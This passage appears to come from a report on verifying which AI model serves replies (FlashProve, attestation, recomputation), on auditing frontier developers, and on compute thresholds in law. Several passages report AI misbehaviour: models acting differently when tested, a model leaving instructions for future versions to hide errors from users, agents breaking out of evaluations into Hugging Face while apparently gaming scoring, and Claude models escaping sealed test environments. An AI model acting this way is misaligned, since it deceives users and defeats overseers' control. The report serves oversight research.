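DiFR, another method from 2025, can work from the model's words alone. The provider and checker agree on the random seed used to choose among likely words, and the same model should then nearly always choose the same ones. DiFR can also compare compressed versions of the model's internal numbers. According to Song, it detected weights rounded to four bits with a nearly perfect AUC, above 0.999. An older method, SVIP, missed fewer than 5 per cent of substitutions and raised false alarms in fewer than 3 per cent of honest cases. If nurses asked 500 questions a day, a 3 per cent rate would mean 15 false alarms, so the hospital would have to look for repeated failures before accusing anyone.

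These methods can't detect a change whose effects are smaller than ordinary rounding differences. This is usually acceptable for a buyer, because a substitution that saves a lot of money tends to change the numbers considerably more.

Access is a bigger obstacle, because the checker needs the weights and the full text of the conversation, and sometimes the seed. The hospital has no copy of the weights, but its vendor does, and the vendor could use TOPLOC or DiFR to check the cloud firm. When a developer serves its own closed model, only the developer being checked has the weights. A regulator would then have to run the check on computers that it and the developer both trust.

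### Attesting the server

Hardware attestation lets a customer check the server without receiving the weights. If the cloud firm uses confidential computing and the chip's signed measurements include the weights, the hospital can compare those measurements with the fingerprints from its March tests.

Song reports that this protection reduced throughput on an H100 by 2.9 per cent with 64 concurrent requests and by 15.4 per cent with one. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents a joint research paper on using confidential computing to protect model weights and user data.

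The hospital would have to trust the chip maker and rely on the chip to resist attacks that infer secrets from its timing or power use. Song also points out that the method works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. And somebody has to review the software behind the fingerprints, because a program that passed some questions to a cheaper model on another server would still have a genuine fingerprint.

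### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces a zero-knowledge proof that particular weights gave a particular reply. The customer doesn't have to trust a chip maker or see the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* credits the company's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography firm StarkWare. The system works in four steps:

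1. Commitment. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and commits to its weights. This takes about 39 minutes per model. Customers download a 6.5 MB file.
2. Reply. The provider answers the customer's request.
3. Proof. A separate program repeats the calculation and proves that the committed weights, given this text, produce this result. On one H100 it handles about 110 tokens a second, and the proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB.
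4. Check. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply. This takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and needs no GPU.

To make the proof, the program writes the calculation as a very large table of whole numbers that must satisfy fixed equations. It then encodes the table with an error-correcting code, the kind of redundancy that lets a scratched disc still play. The code ensures that passing off a table that breaks the equations as valid would produce errors in many places. The program publishes a fingerprint of the encoded table, which determines the positions it must reveal. Checking a modest number of positions will almost certainly expose a false calculation. Random masking keeps the revealed values from disclosing the weights.

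That masking also limits how long a commitment can last. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a competing system, gives a maximum of 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. After that, the provider has to prepare a new commitment.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports the company's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds, making it more than 5,000 times faster, although the two systems may have used different hardware. A start-up called Attestable claims a speed of 53 to 77 tokens a second on another model but hasn't published its code, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the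 firm labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

### What a valid proof covers

In its standard mode, FlashProve checks a single token, the one the model ranks highest after the given text. An optional mode checks every token in a reply but allows some departures from the top choice, so a customer has to ask which tokens the proof covers and how much deviation it allows. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token made no measurable difference to speed. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply the provider cut short would still pass as a shorter reply.

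The whole-number arithmetic causes a more practical problem. Providers normally run models with floating-point numbers, which round differently, and the two versions sometimes prefer different words. Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions on two sets of ordinary text. At 6.8 per cent, a 100-token reply would match throughout only

0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009

of the time, if the disagreements were independent. They probably aren't, and a model's own replies may be more predictable than ordinary text, but Anthropic's tests point the same way. According to Ticong, none of 192 replies from a conventional version of the model matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. An honest provider would often be unable to prove such replies in the strict way, so it would have to serve the whole-number model itself.

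That may be tolerable. Solberg's system, Sable, also produces proofs for a whole-number model, and Solberg wrote software to serve that model. The software generated text slightly faster than a common compressed version of the same model when handling one request at a time, and ran at 79 per cent of that version's speed when handling 32 at once. The converted model was somewhat less accurate at predicting text. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including random sampling and the decision to stop, and work on up to 16,384 tokens, compared with FlashProve's 1,024. But an observer could reconstruct the weights from about 19,000 proofs, so Sable suits only open models. Its proofs are also much larger, at 106 to 477 MiB.

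The customer must also get FlashProve's commitment from someone other than the provider. Otherwise, the provider could commit to a cheap model, give it the expensive model's name, and still supply valid proofs. An independent evaluator could check proofs during its tests and publish the commitment with its results. Customers could then confirm that the model answering them was the one the evaluator tested.

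Anthropic used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is secure. The Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the fast checking program implements the protocol correctly, although that program agreed with a slower Lean version on every test. Anthropic has also warned that the time the system takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, reports that there are no current plans to deploy the system at Anthropic or any other laboratory.

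### Proving one reply in a thousand

In Anthropic's comparison, FlashProve used on average about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, took to process the same text. At the heaviest load, it used 94 times as much. FlashProve takes about 9.3 GPU-seconds for a 1,024-token request, so vLLM takes about 0.13.

For a million such requests, ordinary processing would take roughly 36 GPU-hours. Proving one in every thousand would take another 2.6, which adds

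72 / 1,000 = 7.2 per cent,

or 9.4 per cent at the higher figure. The comparison is with reading text, and a service also spends GPU time on generating replies, so the increase in its whole bill would be smaller.

The other 999 replies would have no proof. If a provider substituted a different model on n replies, the chance that at least one of them would be selected for proof is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000 replies. At 500 questions a day, the hospital would probably catch a complete substitution within six days. If the provider substituted one reply in ten, it would take about two months. Random proofs can therefore deter routine cost-cutting at a modest price. They offer almost no protection against an attacker who alters one important reply, which would have a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping.

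The provider also mustn't know in advance which replies it will have to prove, or it could use the right model only for those. The hospital should decide whether to ask for a proof after the reply arrives, and treat a missing proof as a failure. In Song's design, the provider sends a fingerprint of its records with the finished reply, and the customer then releases a random number that determines what to check. The hospital could also ask for a proof of a particular reply after a medical error, if the vendor had kept the complete request.

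Some newer systems prove only part of the calculation. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of a model, so that many computers can share the work, and includes a way to choose which layers to prove when there isn't enough computing power for all of them. Song's system checks random pieces of the floating-point calculation that the provider actually ran, which avoids the whole-number problem. But at its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every reply and still pass. Tighter limits require more samples and more computation. Even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, proving a reply took about 103 times as long as generating it, and Song suggests proving at most 1 per cent of replies.

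### The parts around the model

Suppose the vendor deletes the chatbot's standing instruction to refer questions about children's doses to a pharmacist. The nurses could then get quite different replies, even though the weights and their fingerprint are the same. In a blog post, Kind distinguishes the integrity of the model from the integrity of the input, the settings and the output. A customer needs to verify all four to know that the service worked as promised.

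A FlashProve proof applies to a particular input, so if the vendor had added hidden instructions to a nurse's question, a proof that used only the question would fail. But the hospital couldn't check the correct proof without seeing those instructions, which vendors often keep secret. To solve this, Song proposes that the provider commit to its hidden instructions and sampling rules as well as its weights. In a trial on a small model, Song's checking program accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 dishonest or malformed ones, including one with altered hidden instructions. The paper is a single researcher's preprint, and nobody has shown that the method works at the scale of a commercial chatbot.

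Document search, tools and filters need their own checks. If the chatbot retrieves an out-of-date guideline or an outside drug database returns the wrong dose, the answer may be wrong even if a proof shows exactly what the model received and produced. If a filter rewrites the model's answer, the text the nurse sees won't match any proof of the model's output.

Good records would help the hospital work out what happened. The vendor could list the fingerprints of the weights, instructions, search index and filters in a manifest, and attach the manifest's fingerprint to every reply in the log. Cesarano and Monperrus describe logging systems that also record retrieved documents and calls to tools. To prevent later editing, each entry could include a fingerprint of the one before:

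hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where H is the hash function. If the hospital stored the latest value each evening, the vendor couldn't rewrite an earlier entry without causing a mismatch. It could still have written a false entry at the time, so the log is much more useful if an attested program writes it or an auditor reruns a sample of the replies. The log would also contain patients' details, and the hospital would have to control who can read it.

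Content labels and watermarks are narrower tools for tracing where a piece of text or a picture came from. A signed label, like a signed model, shows who vouched for the file but not whether the description is accurate, and anyone can publish a copy without the label. A detected watermark is good evidence that the content came from a system using that watermark, if the detector's false positive rate is low, but a short answer about a dose may contain too few words for detection. Neither method identifies which version of a model wrote the text, and Song notes that a provider could put its usual watermark on the output of a cheaper substitute. A missing label or watermark does not show whether a person wrote the text.

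### Models that people run privately

All these methods assume that someone receives a reply from a service and wants to know where it came from. A person who downloads an open model and runs it at home already knows which model it is and has no reason to prove it to anyone. If that person uses it to write malicious software, the victims have no endpoint to query and no provider to attest the server or produce a proof.

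Private use also needs little equipment. The hospital's base model, with 70 billion parameters rounded to four bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes and would fit on a single data-centre GPU. Baker and colleagues limit their verification framework to computing that uses thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. At that scale, two governments could check that developers evaluate the dangers of powerful models before deploying them widely, but they could not use the same methods to find one copy on one machine. A government could try to monitor every computer able to run such a model, but this would be extremely intrusive and would probably still miss some.

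### The served model on the six tests

A customer has only one or two companies to check, and a regulator could cover much of the public use of leading models by checking the main providers. Small hosts of open models are harder to list. Anyone who can pay for access to a model can compare its outputs, but the stronger methods require the model's weights or the provider's cooperation.

Output comparison is the easiest check to evade, since a provider can cheat on some requests and not others. Recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs are much harder to evade on the replies they cover, if the provider can't predict which ones will be checked. Attestation can cover every reply, but it would not satisfy a verifier who believes the chip maker would help the other side.

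The methods also differ in what they expose. Recomputation gives the checker the weights and the conversations, so it often needs a secure site. FlashProve hides the weights, but it requires a public architecture and the checker has to see the full input. Attestation reveals little beyond fingerprints.

Most of these checks happen after a reply, which may be too late for the patient it concerns, though early enough to stop a prolonged substitution. Attestation can happen before the first question. It reduces a busy server's throughput by only a few per cent, whereas a proof of every reply would multiply the cost of the service. Output comparison requires only paying for the extra replies and someone's time to investigate false alarms.

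A proof about one public chatbot would reveal nothing to a rival state about the models a government runs in its own buildings. The rival state would find these methods useful mainly inside declared data centres, where inspectors could rerun a sample of the work. A regulator could do more, by requiring large providers to serve only approved models and, once the technology is ready, to prove that a random sample of replies came from those models.

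The hospital can start now by sending the same prompts every month and comparing the replies with those it saved in March. It can also ask the vendor to recompute a sample of the cloud firm's answers, and it can require notice of any change to the instructions, search index or filters. If the cloud firm offers attestation, it is probably worth paying for, because it covers the nurses' ordinary questions as well as the test prompts.

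## What can auditors verify inside a developer before release?

With some effort, the hospital can check that its nurses are using the model somebody tested. It also needs to know whether the tests were any good and whether the developer disclosed all the results, so someone has to look inside the developer. Just before release is a natural time to do this, because one company is making one decision about a finished model and can still postpone the release if the auditor finds a problem. For an open-weight model, this is also the last chance, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

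An auditor with the weights can run any test, including tests of a version without safeguards to see what would happen if the safeguards failed. The auditor can use logs to check which tests the developer ran and whether it left out bad results, and can ask staff to explain decisions that nobody wrote down. The auditor also needs the developer's safety documents, such as a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use), because they contain the claims to check.

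### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, combined with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. The definition covers developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. It applies to the whole company because a model can do harm even if only its own staff use it.

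The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What could stay hidden | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; sending prompts to the model, reading the company's written statements | We found no evidence of this dangerous ability in the time we had | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
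| AAL-2 | Months; samples of logs and training data, compute records, staff interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release procedure | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; all models and training data, internal messages about safety, continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
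| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to the agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed to write working attack software in 200 attempts. At AAL-1, the auditor would run similar tests and compare the results. At AAL-2, the auditor would also read the logs, and might discover that the developer had made 1,000 attempts and reported the 200 that looked best. At AAL-3, the auditor could find a second model, without safeguards, that the developer used internally and had not mentioned. At AAL-4, the auditor would also check whether someone had altered the logs.

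Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, given enough investment. The 2027 dates look optimistic, because AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on compute accounting and hardware checks that researchers have tried on only a few chips. The cost estimates are very uncertain. Several of the paper's contributors have an interest in more auditing because they work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI companies.

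### What the audit literature covers

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. They searched six databases in November 2024, screened 4,259 documents, including some from their own collection, and kept 58. Most covered more than one part of the system.

| Part of the system | Share of the 58 documents |
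|---|---|
| Data and other inputs | 87.9% |
| Wider social and organisational setting | 77.6% |
| Model | 67.2% |
| Output | 65.5% |
| Place of deployment | 51.7% |
| Interaction with users | 48.3% |

Chips and training compute have no category of their own, and the model is a single category that does not separate pretraining from fine-tuning. Only 29.3 per cent of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. About two thirds proposed an auditing method without applying an existing one. A high figure in the table therefore means that many people have written about a stage, but does not show that auditors can check it.

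The table also overstates auditors' interest in deployment, because the researchers deliberately chose documents that covered more than the model. Davis and colleagues cite another study in which 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3 per cent to the full system. Even in the 58 documents, few audits examined the connections between parts. About 10 per cent assessed compatibility, such as whether two components used matching software versions. Others measured a model's accuracy and treated the result as the accuracy of the whole system.

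Products built on another company's model, like the hospital vendor's, are hard to audit. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied training data and models. This limited what both the company and its auditors could check. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model it uses.

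### What tests of a finished model can miss

Outside testing before release is already common at the largest developers. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks.

These tests cover a small sample of what a model will later do, so they can miss rare failures. If a model answers 3,000 test questions without a failure, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. At a rate just under that, the hospital's nurses, who ask 500 questions a day, would still get a bad answer about every two days, and a service that answered 100 million questions a day would give nearly 100,000 bad answers daily.

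This estimate assumes that the test questions resemble the questions people will ask. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much about a model's behaviour outside the settings where it was tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford evaluation researcher, added that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a system and then to several systems working together.

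Results also depend on the tester's skill and time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that o3 would have scored higher with more effort to draw out its abilities. A test of a dangerous ability therefore shows the minimum a model can do, since a criminal could spend months trying to get more out of the released model.

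Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, showed that models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. More questions of the same kind won't solve this, because the model may recognise all of them. Earlier versions of the model and records of ordinary use inside the company can help. UA.News also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. An auditor who saw only the finished model might have missed this.

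### When release is too late

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later dated the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has also disclosed breaches, in which its Claude models reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and then got into outside organisations' systems.

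An audit at release would have come too late to prevent harm from such tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many dangers depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but the dates support its argument. OpenAI had the logs and the staff, and still took about a week to work out what had happened.

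METR and Redwood Research investigated afterwards. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The counts are probably more reliable than the agents' aim, which METR had to infer.

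An investigation like this can reconstruct an event and correct a developer's account of it. Finding out whether the event was a single failure or part of a wider problem requires more access. In July METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents. Tom's Guide reports that these would involve reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR is now investigating Anthropic's breaches.

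Auditors can also assess a company at regular intervals, whether or not it is about to release anything. METR did this in early 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, so readers had to trust that the companies had not removed anything important.

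### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of frontier AI and promised to bring independent evaluators into his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access comparable to an employee's, and can watch a model during training instead of waiting for the finished version.

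Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying them. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is unlikely to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

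METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives outsiders more reason for confidence. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have since October had office space at Anthropic, company hardware, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

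Anthropic gives its other evaluators fewer rights. UA.News describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety group SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers therefore need to know an independent evaluator's tier to judge how much it could see and whether it could publish freely.

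OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for bad behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. It also plans to test the company's monitoring.
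- Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them.

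Apollo Research's part of the programme tests specific claims, an approach it sets out in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One claim is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. A single clear example would disprove this, but finding none would be weak evidence for the claim unless Apollo had seen most of the internal use and could have recognised an attempt.

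Restrictions on access affect how much the audit results will mean. UA.News reports that Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

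Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right, because the published terms let assessors see only certain projects, for a few weeks or months, and speak only to approved staff. Few employees work under all of those restrictions. Apollo can at least publish an explanation of what it couldn't assess, so readers should be able to tell how much the restrictions mattered.

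METR's access at Anthropic appears to meet most of the AAL-2 assurance requirements and some of those for AAL-3. OpenAI's programme covers parts of AAL-2 in depth but leaves out much of the company. Neither programme would rule out an undisclosed training run. Both were only weeks old at the start of December 2026, so it is too early to judge them by their findings.

### Evidence from staff

Employees know things that documents leave out, such as whether managers shortened a test to meet a deadline. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. An interviewer can ask several people separately about the same decision and compare their accounts with the records. Von Arx thinks conversations with staff also help outsiders find their own blind spots.

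OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee outside that group approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These rules protect OpenAI from mistaken or malicious claims, but they also mean that OpenAI will know about some conversations an employee might have wanted to keep private.

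Whistleblowers can bring up things that no auditor has thought to ask about. Suppose 100 employees know about a hidden training run and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

If only five people know, the chance that at least one of them blows the whistle is 10 per cent. Whistleblowing is therefore better suited to exposing large projects than small secrets. But employees' decisions aren't fully independent, because one dismissal can frighten all of them.

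OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but if staff believed, even mistakenly, that talking to evaluators was dangerous, auditors would learn less from interviewing them.

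At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would also offer rewards to people who reported unaccounted compute or theft. Rewards might attract false reports, so auditors would need other records to check each report against.

### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when it began to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access to the model or its source code, order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose the same fines as for a poor summary of training data. But providers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so an evaluation may begin after people have started using the model.

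Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit can cover a developer's procedures as well as its models, but the developer may release several models between audits. Unless the auditor also reviews each major release, the findings may be out of date for the newest and most capable model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but not an audit. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and describe in their reports on new models how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to give staff a way to report anonymously within the company. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

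The attorney general can also use other laws, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports his allegation that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal records. Those records would be better evidence than a voluntary interview, but the state would get them long after the incidents.

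New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. A 72-hour deadline would get information to a regulator much faster than an annual audit, although the Hugging Face case suggests that a developer may need more than 72 hours to discover that its own system was responsible for an incident.

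The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed it, promising to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. Each company can choose its auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees. If a company does the minimum, the main consequence is damage to its reputation.

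### Audits on the six tests

Only a few companies develop frontier models, but auditors are scarce, and most of them work for small non-profits. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which is a large sum for a non-profit but small compared with the budgets of the companies it examines.

An auditor can obtain better evidence about a developer than anyone else outside the company, but only with the developer's permission or a legal order. This evidence is good for exposing carelessness and selective reporting, but it is much less reliable against a company that sets out to deceive, because it could keep a project off the systems the auditor sees. The auditor can reduce this risk by comparing the company's account with independent figures for its chips and electricity use.

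Auditors can protect a developer's secrets by working at its offices on monitored computers and dividing sensitive material among different teams. Anthropic withholds some details of its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried confidential computing for evaluations, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

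An audit just before release can still stop a dangerous public launch, but embedded evaluators who arrive during training have a better chance of noticing problems while the developer is testing the model or using it internally. An audit costs little compared with training. At an assumed 2 dollars per chip-hour, a run on 10,000 chips for 90 days costs about 43 million dollars, so an AAL-2 audit at 1 million would add about 2 per cent. A long release delay could cost the developer far more than the auditor's fee.

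The hospital can't afford an audit of the base model's developer, but it can ask whether somebody has done one. It should check which version the auditor examined, when, and how much the auditor had to accept without checking. A regulator can gain more from an audit because it can require access, choose or approve the auditor, and punish false statements. A rival state would put little trust in an auditor chosen by the developer or its government. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an agreement between the United States and China might need AAL-4 audits, with inspectors whom both governments accept, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level.

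## Where do the main proposals put the first check, and what do critics answer?

No government can audit everyone who trains or uses AI, so AI rules need a trigger, a condition that determines which companies or models the regulator examines first. Some proposals base it on the amount of computing used to train a model, some on the size of the developer, and some on what customers use the model for. Proposals for agreements between rival states usually combine several checks, because each state expects the other to try to evade any single one.

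### Starting with compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that chips are easier to govern than anything else that goes into an AI model. It rates compute, data, algorithms, skilled staff and the finished model on four properties. Something is detectable if outsiders can notice it, quantifiable if they can measure it, excludable if its owner can stop others from using it, and concentrated if only a few organisations supply it.

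| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Staff | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is a good candidate for the first check because chips are physical objects. When one developer is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use that chip, but any number of people can use a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

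Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate deployment too, but they argue that this would not be enough against the worst dangers. Regulators could not find every copy of a model, especially a copy stolen by a foreign government. A model can also cause harm far from where it runs, for example if someone uses it to design a pathogen and then shares the design.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain how a law could use compute as a filter. A developer whose model exceeded a threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine most of the precautions. They accept that compute is a crude guide to danger. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, which usually brings new abilities, which usually bring new risks, but none of these links is reliable.

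The main advantage is that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can also check it without seeing the weights or the data. The filter also spares small developers, because training costs rise with compute. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, the computing for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million.

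### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework |
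| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours |

California counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds 500 million dollars, so its law already combines a test of the model with a test of the company. A 2023 US executive order also required developers to notify the government of training above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Caputo (2025) notes that the government has since rescinded the order.

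The EU's compute threshold is somewhat flexible. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that the Act also allows classification by benchmarks and other indicators, so a capable model trained with less compute could still be covered. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the Commission can update the threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international frameworks largely agree on what developers should do, including assessing and disclosing risks, but differ on what the rules should cover.

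### How a threshold erodes

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that no government has justified its choice of compute threshold. She also shows that model size is a poor guide to performance. Aya 23, a language model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data and training methods can make up for a great deal of compute.

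These improvements continue every year. If they reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C₀ FLOP today will need

C = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. Two estimates of g are about 3 and about 6. The table applies them to a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, and gives the number of chips that could do the training in three months at the rate per chip assumed earlier.

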